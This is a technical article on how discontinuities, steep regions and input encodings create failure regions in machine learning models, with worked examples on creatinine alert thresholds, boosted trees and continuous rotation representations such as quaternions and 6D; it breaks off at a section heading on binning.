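# Discontinuities and input representation in machine learning models: how they create safety-relevant failure regions

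## What does it mean for a model's output to jump?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted to fit past examples. Hospitals use such models to estimate, from blood tests and vital signs, how likely a patient is to deteriorate or die. Engineers use them to predict whether an aircraft or a chemical plant is drifting towards a fault. A model's output can have a discontinuity, or jump, which is a place where it changes by a definite amount however small the change in the input. People who rely on a model tend not to expect this, because most of the quantities it deals with vary gradually. They expect two patients with almost identical blood results to get almost identical risks. A jump may come from the model's structure, the training data, the cut-off that turns a score into a decision, or the encoding (also called the input representation),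 which is the rule that turns a state of the world into the numbers, categories or fragments of text that the model receives. Jumps matter for safety because they can create or border a failure region, a connected set of inputs on which the system's output is wrong or unsafe.

### From a state of the world to an action

Several steps lie between a patient's condition and a treatment. An instrument takes a measurement, software encodes the reading, and the model computes a score from the encoding. A decision threshold then turns the score into a choice, such as alert or no alert, and a nurse or a control system acts on the choice. A chemical plant has the same chain, with a temperature sensor at one end and a shutdown valve at the other. Write $s$ for the state and $M$, $E$, $f$, $T$ and $A$ for measurement, encoding, model, threshold and action. The action taken in state $s$ is then a composition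 of functions, each applied to the result of the one inside it:

$$a(s) = A(T(f(E(M(s)))))$$

A composition of continuous functions is continuous. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) bases a method for checking software on this fact. The same fact implies that if the action jumps while the state changes smoothly, at least one function in the chain from state to action is discontinuous. A single discontinuity anywhere in the chain can make the action jump, but a later function sometimes cancels it. For example, longitude jumps from −180 to 180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific, but a program that uses only the cosine of longitude gets the same number on both sides.

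In February 2007, several US Air Force F-22s lost navigation and communications as they crossed the international date line on the way to Japan, and tanker aircraft had to escort them to Hawaii, according to Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007). iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* attributes the problem to longitude, which changes there from W179.99 to E180. As signed numbers, those longitudes are almost 360 degrees apart, although the aircraft has flown only about a kilometre. The Air Force refused to specify the cause, and *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (2013) blames the handling of dates instead. On either account, the discontinuity was in how the software encoded longitude or date, since nothing physical changes at the line.

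In ordinary software, jumps usually come from branches, which are instructions of the form "if this, do A, otherwise do B". A branch causes no jump if both sides give the same output at the point where the program switches between them. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of the absolute value of $x$, where the program switches from $-x$ to $x$ at zero and both equal zero. A decision threshold always causes a jump, because its two sides give different outputs, such as "alert" and "no alert", with nothing in between. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with bounded sensitivity, concludes that any classifier that does not give every input the same class must be discontinuous. An action can also jump when the score used to choose it changes only slightly. In route planning, if every road gets slightly longer, the length of the shortest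 route grows slightly, but the route itself may switch to entirely different roads.

### Continuity, jumps and steep regions

A function $f$ is continuous at an input $x$ if, for any limit $\varepsilon$ on the output change, some small enough input change $\delta$ respects it. With $d$ for the distance between inputs:

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists \delta > 0 : \quad d(x, x') < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| < \varepsilon$$

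A jump at a value $c$ of a single input is a gap that stays open as one approaches $c$ from both sides. The limit below is the size of the jump:

$$\lim_{h \to 0^+} |f(c+h) - f(c-h)| > 0$$

Taken literally, these definitions let nearly every deployed system off. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that a program is always continuous in a whole-number input, because the only arbitrarily small change to a whole number is no change. Laboratories report creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, in steps such as 0.01 mg/dL. Strictly speaking, then, no model that reads those reports can jump. The opposite problem arises too. The function $e^x$ is continuous everywhere and still magnifies input errors enormously. What matters in practice is how far the output moves across a tolerance fixed in advance, and *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point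 programs* (2012) builds its definition of robustness on that idea. A steep region is a range of inputs on which $f$ is continuous but moves by at least $\Delta$, the smallest output change that matters, within $\delta$, the precision of real measurements:

$$\max_{d(x,x') \le \delta} |f(x) - f(x')| \ge \Delta$$

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on steepness. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region:

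$$L = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{d(x,x')}$$

A straight line of slope 0.5 has $L = 0.5$. A function with a jump inside the region has no finite $L$. When functions are applied in sequence, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole, so two functions that each at most double a change can together at most quadruple it. This bound is often loose, because the next function may barely respond to the changes that the previous one amplifies most.

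### Which cases count as near

Every formula above contains a distance $d$, and a poor choice of $d$ makes all of them misleading. A creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL is the same measurement as about 309 micromoles per litre, though the numbers are far apart. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from computer security. Adding a few characters to a database query can turn a request for one record into a request for the whole table, while shuffling all the bytes of a file doesn't change how many times a given byte appears. The paper proposes comparing the properties that matter instead of the raw data. But bounds on properties no longer combine automatically along a chain, because the property one link preserves may not be the one the next link depends on. For example, even if an encoder keeps a reading accurate to 0.1 mg/dL, the remaining error can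 change the output of a model that depends on whether the reading exceeds 3.5.

Nearness therefore has to come from the world. Two cases are near when their difference is too small to justify different treatment, and for a blood test part of the answer is measurable. Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring*, collected 22 months of quality-control data from 32 analysers in Malaysian primary care. The median analytical variation for creatinine was 2.7% to 3.5%, depending on concentration. A person's own level also fluctuates, by 4.4% on the figure they used. The reference change value combines the two into the smallest difference between consecutive results that probably reflects a real change:

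$$\text{RCV} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{CV_a^2 + CV_i^2}$$

Here $CV_a$ is the analytical variation and $CV_i$ is the variation within a person. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for error in both results, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For creatinine the formula gives 14% to 16%, or roughly 0.5 mg/dL at a level of 3.5 mg/dL. Readings of 3.49 and 3.51 differ by only 0.6%, so a second run of the same two tubes could easily reverse their order.

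The change in creatinine needed to exceed noise depends on choices such as the confidence level. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses 99% confidence and gets 19%, while *GFR estimation is complicated by a high incidence of non-steady-state serum creatinine*, a study of emergency patients, uses a rise of 18% or a fall of 15%. Two readings that differ by less than the noise can still mean different things clinically. A patient whose creatinine went from 1.0 to 3.49 overnight is in a different situation from one who has lived at 3.51 for years, and a model that receives only the latest reading cannot tell them apart.

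Small differences also add up. A reading of 3.0 is near 3.2, 3.2 is near 3.4, and so on up to 6.0, which is far from 3.0. A rule that treated every near pair alike would therefore have to treat all patients alike. Any threshold will separate some pair of patients with similar readings, so the practical questions are where to put it and what happens to those two patients.

### A worked example: creatinine at 3.5 mg/dL

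*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) points out that APACHE II and SOFA, two scores that intensive care units use to grade severity of illness, both have a creatinine threshold at 3.5. Suppose a model works in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a risk $p$, and adds 0.6 when creatinine passes 3.5. If a patient's other results put the log-odds at −2.0, the risk below the threshold is $1/(1+e^{2.0})$, or 11.9%. Above it, the log-odds are −1.4 and the risk is 19.8%. If the hospital sends an alert at 15%, this patient would trigger one with a reading of 3.51 but not 3.49.

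If a ramp replaced the step and added the same 0.6 log-odds evenly between 2.9 and 4.1 mg/dL, its slope would be 0.5 log-odds per mg/dL.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk, step model | Alert? | Risk, ramp model | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.42 | 11.9% | no | 14.9% | no |
| 3.44 | 11.9% | no | 15.1% | yes |
| 3.49 | 11.9% | no | 15.4% | yes |
| 3.51 | 19.8% | yes | 15.5% | yes |

With the ramp, two nearly equal readings can still lead to different actions, now around 3.43 mg/dL instead of 3.5, but the model's output no longer jumps. A clinician who sees 14.9% and knows the threshold is 15% can tell that the case is borderline and order another test. When the output does jump, a clinician who sees 11.9% has no such warning, even though the next reading may raise the figure by two thirds. Squeezing the ramp into the interval from 3.49 to 3.51 would create a steep region, with a slope of 30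 log-odds per mg/dL. The model would be mathematically continuous, but for the clinician it would be no different from one that jumps.

### The margin rule

A known Lipschitz constant $L$ lets us calculate how much input change a borderline score is guaranteed to tolerate without crossing the threshold. An input change of size $d$ moves the score by at most $L \times d$. A score at distance $m$ from the threshold must move by at least $m$ to cross it, so no input change smaller than $m/L$ can alter the decision.

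On the ramp, $L$ is 0.5 per mg/dL. A patient whose log-odds are 0.05 below the threshold, at a risk of 14.4%, has a guaranteed distance of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 mg/dL. That is about one standard deviation of analytical error at this level, so if the errors follow a bell curve, instrument noise alone would trigger the alert in roughly one reading in six. A patient needs a margin of 0.25 log-odds to withstand a swing of 0.5 mg/dL, which means a risk below 12.1% or above 18.5%. Ordinary variation in creatinine could reverse the decision for anyone in between. The rule gives no protection for the step model on any range that includes 3.5, because $L$ is infinite there.

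Models that choose among several classes need a small correction, because the winning score can fall while the runner-up rises. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) therefore divides the gap between the two scores by $\sqrt{2}L$ when distances are Euclidean, and Brau and colleagues give the version for other distances. Brau and colleagues also note that $L$ is unknown for an ordinary trained network, and that multiplying the constants of its layers usually gives a value so large that the guaranteed distance is almost zero.

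### When a jump is a failure

Some jumps in a model's output are correct. Lengerich and colleagues found that the use of continuous dialysis in one hospital's intensive care records rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL, so the probability of dialysis that a model predicts should rise sharply there too. Doctors often set drug doses by bands of kidney function, and software that reports the band has to switch at the edge of each one. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method* (2026) treats engineering failure as a system's response passing a critical value, so there is a boundary between the physical properties that lead to failure and those that don't. A classifier that reports which side a system is on must jump at that boundary, and smoothing the jump would make its output less precise.

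A jump becomes a failure when the output on one side is wrong or unsafe. With $G(x)$ for the set of acceptable outputs at input $x$, a failure region is a connected set $R$ on which the output always falls outside it:

$$R \subseteq \{x : f(x) \notin G(x)\}, \quad R \text{ connected}$$

For an alert system, $f$ in this formula includes the alert threshold as well as the score. Suppose the patients' true risk follows the ramp, but the hospital uses the step model. Every patient between 3.43 and 3.50 mg/dL should trigger an alert but doesn't. That interval is the failure region, and the jump is only its upper edge. The model's output is flat within the interval, so someone searching for sudden changes would find the edge but could easily mistake the correct side for the faulty one. If the true risk follows the step and the hospital uses the ramp, patients in the same interval trigger false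 alarms.

Software testers adopted the term "failure region" because failures cluster. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites several independent findings that the neighbours of a failing input usually fail too, and that failing inputs form blocks or strips more often than scattered points. That evidence comes from conventional programs, but *Where World Models Break* (2026) reports something similar in learned models that predict how a simulated environment will unfold. New valid starting conditions near those with the worst predictions also had larger errors than those near middling or random conditions. In a separate navigation test, switching to another valid starting point raised the error in predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The search targeted bad cases, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how common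 they are.

The size of a region matters less than how often real cases fall in it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of encountering each input that gets an incorrect response. This definition doesn't depend on smoothness. Brau and colleagues similarly warn that a robustness certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that ignored creatinine would have a Lipschitz constant of zero for that input and would pass every test of stability to changes in it, but the score would stay at 11.9% even as a patient's kidneys failed.

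## Which models jump, and where must a continuous one fail?

A tree ensemble adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Its prediction can jump at one creatinine value and then stay the same at every higher value. A standard neural network is continuous, so its output never jumps in the strict sense, but for some tasks any continuous model must be badly wrong on some input.

### How trees build a jump

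A decision tree makes a series of comparisons, each between one input and a fixed number. One comparison might be whether creatinine exceeds 3.5 mg/dL, and the next whether the patient is over 65. The last comparison leads to a leaf, and every patient who reaches the same leaf gets the same output. On a chart of creatinine against age, each comparison is a line parallel to one axis, so the leaves are rectangles. With more inputs, they are boxes. The output changes abruptly at the wall between two boxes unless both have the same output. If no patient passes through more than five comparisons, the tree has at most 32 boxes, so it can give at most 32 different risk estimates.

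A random forest averages trees fitted separately to random samples of the data. Boosting builds trees in sequence. Each new tree predicts the remaining error of the sum so far, and the algorithm adds a fraction of that prediction, called the learning rate. Adding or averaging piecewise-constant functions gives another piecewise-constant function, so an ensemble also divides the inputs into boxes, but into far more of them than a single tree does. Hundreds of trees with different thresholds can form a staircase so fine that it looks smooth on a chart. If many trees share a threshold, however, their steps add up there.

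Three trees are enough to work this out by hand. Suppose a boosted model starts every patient at log-odds of −2.15 and adds these amounts:

| Tree | Condition | Added log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | creatinine up to 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | creatinine above 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | age up to 65 | 0 |
| 2 | age over 65, creatinine up to 3.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | age over 65, creatinine above 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | creatinine up to 2.0 | −0.10 |
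| 3 | creatinine above 2.0 and up to 3.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | creatinine above 3.5 | 0.20 |

For a 70-year-old with a creatinine of 3.49, the three trees add 0, 0.10 and 0.05, which brings the log-odds to −2.00 and the risk to 11.9%. At 3.51 they add 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, which brings the log-odds to −1.40 and the risk to 19.8%. No tree contributes more than 0.25 to the change, but together they produce the 0.6 jump of the step model in the previous section. For a 50-year-old, the same two readings give risks of 10.9% and 15.4%, a jump of 0.4 in log-odds. The size of a jump in one input can therefore depend on the other inputs, so a curve plotted for one patient may not hold for another.

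If tree 1's threshold were 3.3 and tree 3's upper threshold were 3.7, the 70-year-old's log-odds would rise by 0.25 at 3.3, 0.20 at 3.5 and 0.15 at 3.7. The largest single jump would be less than half what it was. But the whole rise would still happen within 0.4 mg/dL, and noise alone can make two results for an unchanged patient differ by about 0.5 mg/dL, so spreading the thresholds this narrowly doesn't make the score any more stable against ordinary variation.

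Thresholds line up because of the way the algorithm picks them. At each split it tries many candidate values and keeps the one that reduces the error most. If outcomes in the training data change abruptly at 3.5, that value wins in the first tree. The learning rate then shrinks the correction, so most of the discrepancy remains for the next tree to find in the same place. In the simplest case, with one input, a clean step in the data and squared error as the measure, $n$ trees with learning rate $\eta$ reproduce this fraction of the step:

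$$1 - (1-\eta)^n$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, one tree reproduces 10% of the step and 22 trees reproduce 90%. Developers use small learning rates to stop a boosted model from fitting noise, but the model can still build a large jump. The jump is spread over many trees, so inspecting them one at a time doesn't reveal it.

The same three trees also fail to distinguish between creatinine readings above 3.5. None of them has a higher creatinine threshold, so readings of 3.51 and 9.0 get identical scores.

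### Other models that jump

A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the stored cases most similar to the new one. If the two closest stored patients had creatinine levels of 3.2 and 3.6, and only the second died, the prediction switches from survival to death at 3.4, which is the midpoint between their levels and has no medical significance. Averaging over five neighbours makes the change smaller, but replacing one neighbour with another can still move the estimated death rate by 20 percentage points.

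Some large networks contain several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each input to the expert with the highest routing score. Even if every expert is continuous, the network's output can jump where the top two routing scores tie, because the router switches from one expert to another. The size of the jump depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ there, which may never have been measured.

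Rounding also creates jumps, as does any controller that can only choose from a fixed list of actions. A pump with settings of 10 and 20 ml an hour has to switch between them at some input. A classifier that reports only its top class can reverse its answer when two scores change from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501. In these cases a system can usually display the continuous quantity behind the jump, as the ramp model did with its risk, but a tree ensemble has no smoother quantity to display.

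### Why ordinary networks are continuous

A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All these operations are continuous, so the network is too.

The weights also give an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. The norm $\|W\|$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The ReLU never widens the difference between two numbers, so a network with $k$ layers satisfies

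$$L \le \|W_1\| \times \|W_2\| \times \cdots \times \|W_k\|$$

This bound is usually far too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave the inputs unchanged, which makes $L$ equal to 1.

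The ReLU makes the bound even looser. A network can compute $x$ itself as $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$. Each of the two layers has a norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2, although the function's slope is 1 everywhere. The bound is too large because it includes the case where both units are active at once, which never happens. Such errors multiply with depth, so if each of ten layers doubles the bound unnecessarily, the result is about a thousand times too large. A later section covers what tighter calculations can prove.

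### What a network does with a step

A finite Lipschitz constant doesn't make a network gentle. Two ReLU units are enough to build this function of creatinine:

$$30\max(0, x - 3.49) - 30\max(0, x - 3.51)$$

It is 0 below 3.49 and 0.6 above 3.51, which reproduces the steep region from the previous section.

Training pushes a network towards such a shape whenever the data contain a step. If two patients' readings are a distance $d$ apart and their targets differ by 0.6, a continuous function that fits both must have a slope of at least $0.6/d$ somewhere between them. The slope must reach at least 3 if the readings are 0.2 mg/dL apart, and at least 30 if they are 0.02 apart. Fitting more data near the step therefore requires a steeper network. Steps are also hard for networks to fit. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier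 work in which networks trained on functions with jumps needed many units and many rounds of training and still gave poor results.

Inside the steep region, the network's output lies between the two levels, and the harm depends on what a halfway value means. A risk halfway between 11.9% and 19.8% is believable, but the number halfway between compass bearings of 359° and 1° is 180°, which points in the opposite direction. *PosePlaner* (2026), a paper on correcting networks that estimate position and orientation, describes the same effect near such a cut, where the network averages two conflicting targets and is drawn towards a value that matches neither.

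### The half-turn theorem

Xiang and Li (2020) prove in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that nothing, including more data or a larger network, can remove this error as long as the network is continuous. In the simplest case, a camera looks down at a part on a conveyor belt, and a network reports the part's rotation as a single number. Any continuous function that does this is wrong by exactly 180° for some orientation.

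The proof needs only the intermediate value theorem, which states that a continuous function takes every value between its values at two points. Let $R(t)$ be the rotation by an angle $t$, in radians, and let $f$ be any continuous function from rotations to real numbers. Define the gap between the true angle and the output as

$$v(t) = t - f(R(t)), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2\pi$$

After a full turn the part looks exactly as it did at the start, so $R(2\pi) = R(0)$ and $f$ gives the same output. The true angle has meanwhile grown by $2\pi$, and so has the gap:

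$$v(2\pi) = v(0) + 2\pi$$

The odd multiples of $\pi$ are $2\pi$ apart, so at least one of them lies between $v(0)$ and $v(2\pi)$. Because $v$ is continuous, it equals that odd multiple at some angle $t_0$. An output that is off by $\pi$, $3\pi$ or $-\pi$ is off by half a turn, which completes the proof. (In Xiang and Li's brief sketch the gap reaches $\pi$ itself, which doesn't always happen. If the output is always $4\pi$, the gap runs from $-4\pi$ to $-2\pi$ and passes $-3\pi$ instead. The conclusion is the same.)

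Suppose a network outputs a part's angle correctly from 0° to 350°. Its output must return to 0° by the end of the turn, and if it does so linearly, it falls by 35° for every degree the part turns. At 355°, the output is 175°, an error of 180°. The error exceeds 90° from 352.5° to 357.5°, so if parts arrive at random angles, about one in 72 falls in this failure region. Better training might confine the drop to the last degree. Only one part in 720 would then have an error above 90°, but the worst error would still be 180°.

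The theorem doesn't apply to models that jump. A decision tree can output 359° on one side of the cut and 1° on the other and be nearly right on both. The output should jump in this task, and a continuous model fails because it can't.

A network can also avoid this failure by outputting two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle, which return to their starting values after a full turn. A fixed formula then recovers the rotation, and it fails only if both outputs are zero. The next section covers a similar mismatch that can arise when a cyclic quantity, such as the time of day, is an input.

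### Rotations in three dimensions

Engineers working on robots, aircraft and motion-capture systems can write a three-dimensional rotation in several ways. Euler angles are three successive turns about fixed axes. The axis-angle form gives one axis and the angle of the turn around it. A unit quaternion is four numbers whose squares add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues asked which of these a continuous network can produce without large errors.

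They define a representation as a pair of functions. The function $g$ converts a rotation $R$ into a list of numbers, and $h$ converts the list back, so that $h(g(R)) = R$ for every rotation. They call the representation continuous if $g$ is continuous. The condition applies to $g$ because the network has to produce the numbers that $g$ assigns, so if $g$ jumps, two nearly identical orientations need very different outputs.

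Quaternions fail this condition because a quaternion $q$ and its negative $-q$ stand for the same rotation. When an object makes one full turn about a vertical axis, it returns to its starting orientation, but its quaternion moves smoothly from $(1,0,0,0)$ to $(-1,0,0,0)$. A rule that picks one of the two signs for each rotation must therefore switch signs somewhere during the turn. Requiring the first number to be positive, for example, puts the switch at rotations of 180°.

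Zhou and colleagues show that no list of four or fewer numbers can represent all 3D rotations continuously. A continuous representation would have to place the rotations in ordinary space so that nearby rotations stay close together and no two share a point. The set of 3D rotations has the same shape as real projective space, which, by a known theorem, fits into five dimensions but not into four.

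Their six-number representation, known as 6D, consists of the first two columns of the rotation matrix, the 3×3 grid of numbers that computes where each point goes. A network's six outputs form two vectors, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which will rarely be exact columns of such a matrix. The following steps, a form of the Gram–Schmidt process, turn them into one. $N$ scales a vector to length 1:

$$b_1 = N(a_1), \qquad b_2 = N\big(a_2 - (b_1 \cdot a_2)\,b_1\big), \qquad b_3 = b_1 \times b_2$$

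For instance, if the network produces $a_1 = (2,0,0)$ and $a_2 = (1,3,0)$, then $b_1$ is $(1,0,0)$. Removing the part of $a_2$ along $b_1$ leaves $(0,3,0)$, so $b_2$ is $(0,1,0)$, and the cross product gives $b_3 = (0,0,1)$. The steps fail if either vector is zero or if both lie on the same line. Near those cases, a small change in the raw outputs can change the rotation a lot, even though $g$ is continuous. Zhou and colleagues also compress the six numbers to five, but the shorter version was no better in their tests.

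### What the errors look like in practice

Zhou and colleagues first tested the representations on a task with no other source of difficulty. A small network received a rotation matrix and had to output the same rotation in a given representation, which a fixed formula converted back into a matrix. They tested it on 100,000 random rotations. With quaternions, axis-angle and Euler angles, most errors were below 25° but some reached 180°. With the continuous 5D and 6D representations, no error exceeded 2°. Their procedure for drawing random rotations favours small turns, as Xiang and Li point out in general terms, but the continuous representations also did better in an additional run with uniform sampling.

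Two more realistic tests gave the same ranking. In one, networks estimated the rotation between two clouds of points from the surface of an aeroplane model. With 6D, about 95% of errors were below 5°, whereas with Euler angles about 10% were above 25°. In the other, networks estimated the joint rotations of a human figure from the positions of its joints, using recordings that included dancing and martial arts. The three- and four-number representations produced more position errors of over 10 cm.

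Xiang and Li found two gaps in the case for continuous representations. The first is theoretical. Showing that one particular rule for picking quaternion signs must jump doesn't exclude the possibility that a network finds a better rule, and it doesn't say how large the error has to be. They closed this gap with the argument from the conveyor belt. Two quaternions $p$ and $q$ stand for rotations that differ by an angle of

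$$2\arccos|p \cdot q|$$

Over a full turn, the true quaternion ends at the negative of its starting value, while the network's output returns to where it began. Their product $p \cdot q$ therefore changes sign and passes through zero, where the formula gives 180°. The same limit holds for Euler angles.

Xiang and Li's other objection concerns the aeroplane test, where the largest error was close to 180° with every representation, including 6D. They think these errors arose because the networks generalised poorly to aeroplanes that weren't in the training data, which hid the effect of continuity. They therefore trained and tested each network on a single object, so that only its rotation varied. They also repeated the conversion of rotation matrices with 100 million test rotations.

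| Network output | Matrix conversion, mean error | Matrix conversion, largest error | Object without symmetry, largest error | Symmetric object, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quaternion | 0.33° | 180.0° | 180.0° | 116.3° |
| 6D | 0.02° | 0.1° | 3.7° | 115.6° |
| Four quaternions and a selector | 0.02° | 0.1° | 5.9° | 4.8° |
| Four 6D outputs and a selector | not reported | not reported | not reported | 3.1° |

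The single quaternion's average error of a third of a degree would look excellent in most accuracy reports. Random sampling will almost never hit the rare rotations where the error is exactly 180°, but the largest error in the samples was within a thousandth of a degree of 180°.

### Symmetric objects and the self-selecting ensemble

The last column of the table shows where 6D stops helping. Xiang and Li's symmetric object looks the same after a half-turn about any of three perpendicular axes, as a brick does. The network ignores the order of the points, so four rotations of the object produce the same input. Any of the four counts as correct, and the error is the distance to the nearest one.

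Suppose the object starts in one orientation and turns smoothly until it looks the same again. The input is then back at its starting value, so the network's output is too. But an output that followed the object correctly throughout would end half a turn from where it began. No continuous function can do both, whatever representation it uses. Xiang and Li prove that for this symmetry the largest error is at least 120°. For an object with the symmetry of a cube, their formula gives about 63°, because there are more correct answers and the nearest is never very far away. For an object with a single axis of symmetry, such as a pyramid with a square base, the bound is again the full 180°. Their bounds cover every finite symmetry that includes a half-turn, and they expect 180° for the remaining ones.

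The proposed remedy, a self-selecting ensemble, allows a jump but puts it where it does no harm. Several continuous functions each estimate the rotation, and a classifier picks which estimate to use. Two functions are enough for the part on the conveyor belt. One is correct within 120° of the zero position and the other is correct everywhere more than 60° from it, so at least one is correct at every angle. During training, each function's error counts in proportion to the weight the classifier gives that function, so even large errors aren't penalized where that weight is zero.

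Three-dimensional rotations need four quaternion functions. The squares of a quaternion's four numbers add up to 1, so at least one number has an absolute value of 0.5 or more. Each function can therefore handle the rotations where a different one of the four numbers is that large. Xiang and Li use the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result about functions on spheres, to show that three functions are too few, because for any three there is a rotation that all three get wrong by 180°. In their experiments, the largest error was 178.7° with three functions and 0.1° with four.

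Switching between two accurate functions may change the sign of all four numbers in a quaternion, but the rotation stays the same. If the object is symmetric, such as a brick, the reported rotation itself may jump by half a turn while the object barely moves. The readings before and after the jump are both correct, and a robot that only needs to grip the brick can use either. But a program that averages successive readings to reduce noise could produce an orientation that matches neither, so the rest of the system has to treat the two as equivalent.

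### When a continuous representation helps

Geist, Frey and colleagues (2024) agree with the earlier mathematics but narrow the advice. In *Learning with 3D rotations, a hitchhiker's guide to SO(3)*, they separate networks that output a rotation from those that receive one as input. For outputs, they recommend 6D or the nine-number 9D, which maps any 3×3 grid of numbers to the nearest rotation matrix. They don't regard a jump in the representation as an obstacle to learning when the rotation is an input, because the network doesn't have to reproduce the jump. The longer representations still gave better results for inputs.

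A popular fix for quaternions is to change how training measures error, so that $q$ and $-q$ count as equal. Geist and colleagues conclude that this doesn't remove the discontinuity, since the network must still produce very different numbers for similar inputs. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Xiang and Li support this conclusion, since both groups measured error between the rotations themselves and still found errors of 180°. In Geist and colleagues' test on aeroplane models, treating the two signs as equal made quaternions perform worse.

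Allowing only one sign works if all the rotations are small. Geist and colleagues' condition amounts to keeping rotations within 60° of the resting position, away from the switch at 180°. They suspect this is why quaternions did about as well as 6D and 9D on a well-known set of household-object images, most of which seem to involve small rotations.

Pravdová, Gajdošech and colleagues (2024), in *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning*, trained an image network to estimate the rotation of a computer-generated object. The lowest average error was 2.0° with 6D, 5.3° with quaternions and 9.8° with Euler angles. Sorting each Euler angle into one-degree bins and treating the task as classification gave 19.7° at best. On a single-coloured version of the object, the 5D representation's average error was 90° or 2.7°, depending on the measure of error used in training. They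 trained each network only once, so some of these differences may be chance, but continuity clearly didn't guarantee a good result. On 3D scans of industrial bins, even the lowest average error was 18.4°.

Gains in large systems can be modest. *SAM 3D* (2025), which describes a model that reconstructs 3D objects from images, reports that replacing quaternions with a 6D representation cut the rotation error from 17.96 to 15.54 on 216 test objects. The change also made the reconstructed shapes slightly less accurate, raising their average distance from the true surface from 0.0061 to 0.0074. Rescaling the six numbers to match the statistics of the training data lowered the rotation error to 14.59 and the distance to 0.0049.

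Researchers still disagree about how best to train these networks. Zhou et al. and Geist et al. found that networks did worse when they predicted the entries of the rotation matrix directly. *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD* (2026) nevertheless favours converting the output to a valid rotation only when the network is in use, not during training. The nine-number representation is continuous either way, so the disagreement is about how well the networks learn.

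The clearest exception to the advice comes from robots that learn by trial and error. Schuck, Samy and Schoellig (2025), in *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of commanding a rotation. The best overall was a vector of three numbers that describes a turn relative to the robot's current orientation. The vector's direction gives the axis of the turn, and its length gives the angle. By the theorem, no three-number representation can be continuous over all rotations. This one breaks down at turns of 180°, but a robot that can turn only a little at each step never makes one that large. When a simulated arm had to pick up a cube and set it down in a given orientation, the success rate was 69.8% with these relative turns, 54.1% with full rotation matrices, 46.7% with quaternions and 32.3% with Euler angles.

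Euler angles, the worst choice in that task, still came second in Schuck and colleagues' drone experiments. A drone has to stay close to upright or it crashes, and the orientations where Euler angles break down are far from upright. A controller meant to recover from a tumble would have to work in those orientations, which the other controllers never reach.

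## How does the way an input is encoded create or hide a jump?

An encoding can fail by separating similar cases, so that two almost identical patients become very different inputs. Even a smooth model may then give them very different outputs. An encoding can also fail by merging patients who need different treatment into the same input, in which case every model must give them the same output.

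### Both errors on a 24-hour clock

Suppose a model receives the time of day as hours since midnight. Readings at 23:55 and 00:05 are ten minutes apart, but the model receives 23.92 and 0.08, which differ by 23.8. If its Lipschitz constant is 0.1 log-odds per hour, its output can change by at most 0.017 log-odds over ten minutes in the afternoon, but by up to 2.4 over the ten minutes that span midnight. The model may still learn to treat the two readings alike if the training data include enough cases from both sides of midnight, but its smoothness no longer guarantees similar outputs. As with rotations, a jump in the input is less of an obstacle than a required jump in the output.

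The usual remedy is to place the hour $t$ on a circle:

$$E(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{24},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{24}\right)$$

The two readings are now 0.044 apart, like any other pair ten minutes apart, while noon and midnight are 2 apart. The model needs both coordinates, because the sine alone gives 03:00 and 09:00 the same value, 0.707. The circle causes a problem when something does change at midnight. If nurses restart a running total of a patient's urine output then, a total of 100 ml is worrying at 23:55 but normal at 00:05. The circle places those two inputs close together, so a continuous model's output must change steeply between them to tell them apart.

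Merging is the harder error to repair. Write $G(s)$ for the set of acceptable outputs in state $s$. If an encoding $E$ turns two states into the same input, and no output is acceptable in both, then every model $f$ fails in at least one of them:

$$E(s)=E(s'),\quad G(s)\cap G(s')=\varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; f(E(s))\notin G(s)\ \text{ or }\ f(E(s'))\notin G(s')$$

Suppose a group of patients share the same input, but three quarters of them have a 5% risk of dying and the rest have a 45% risk. The best single estimate for the group is 15%. This estimate is right on average and never jumps, but a hospital that sends alerts at 20% would miss all the high-risk patients. More data or a larger network can't help. Leaving out a relevant input has the same effect, as a later section shows for a patient's previous drug dose.

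### What bins do to a measurement

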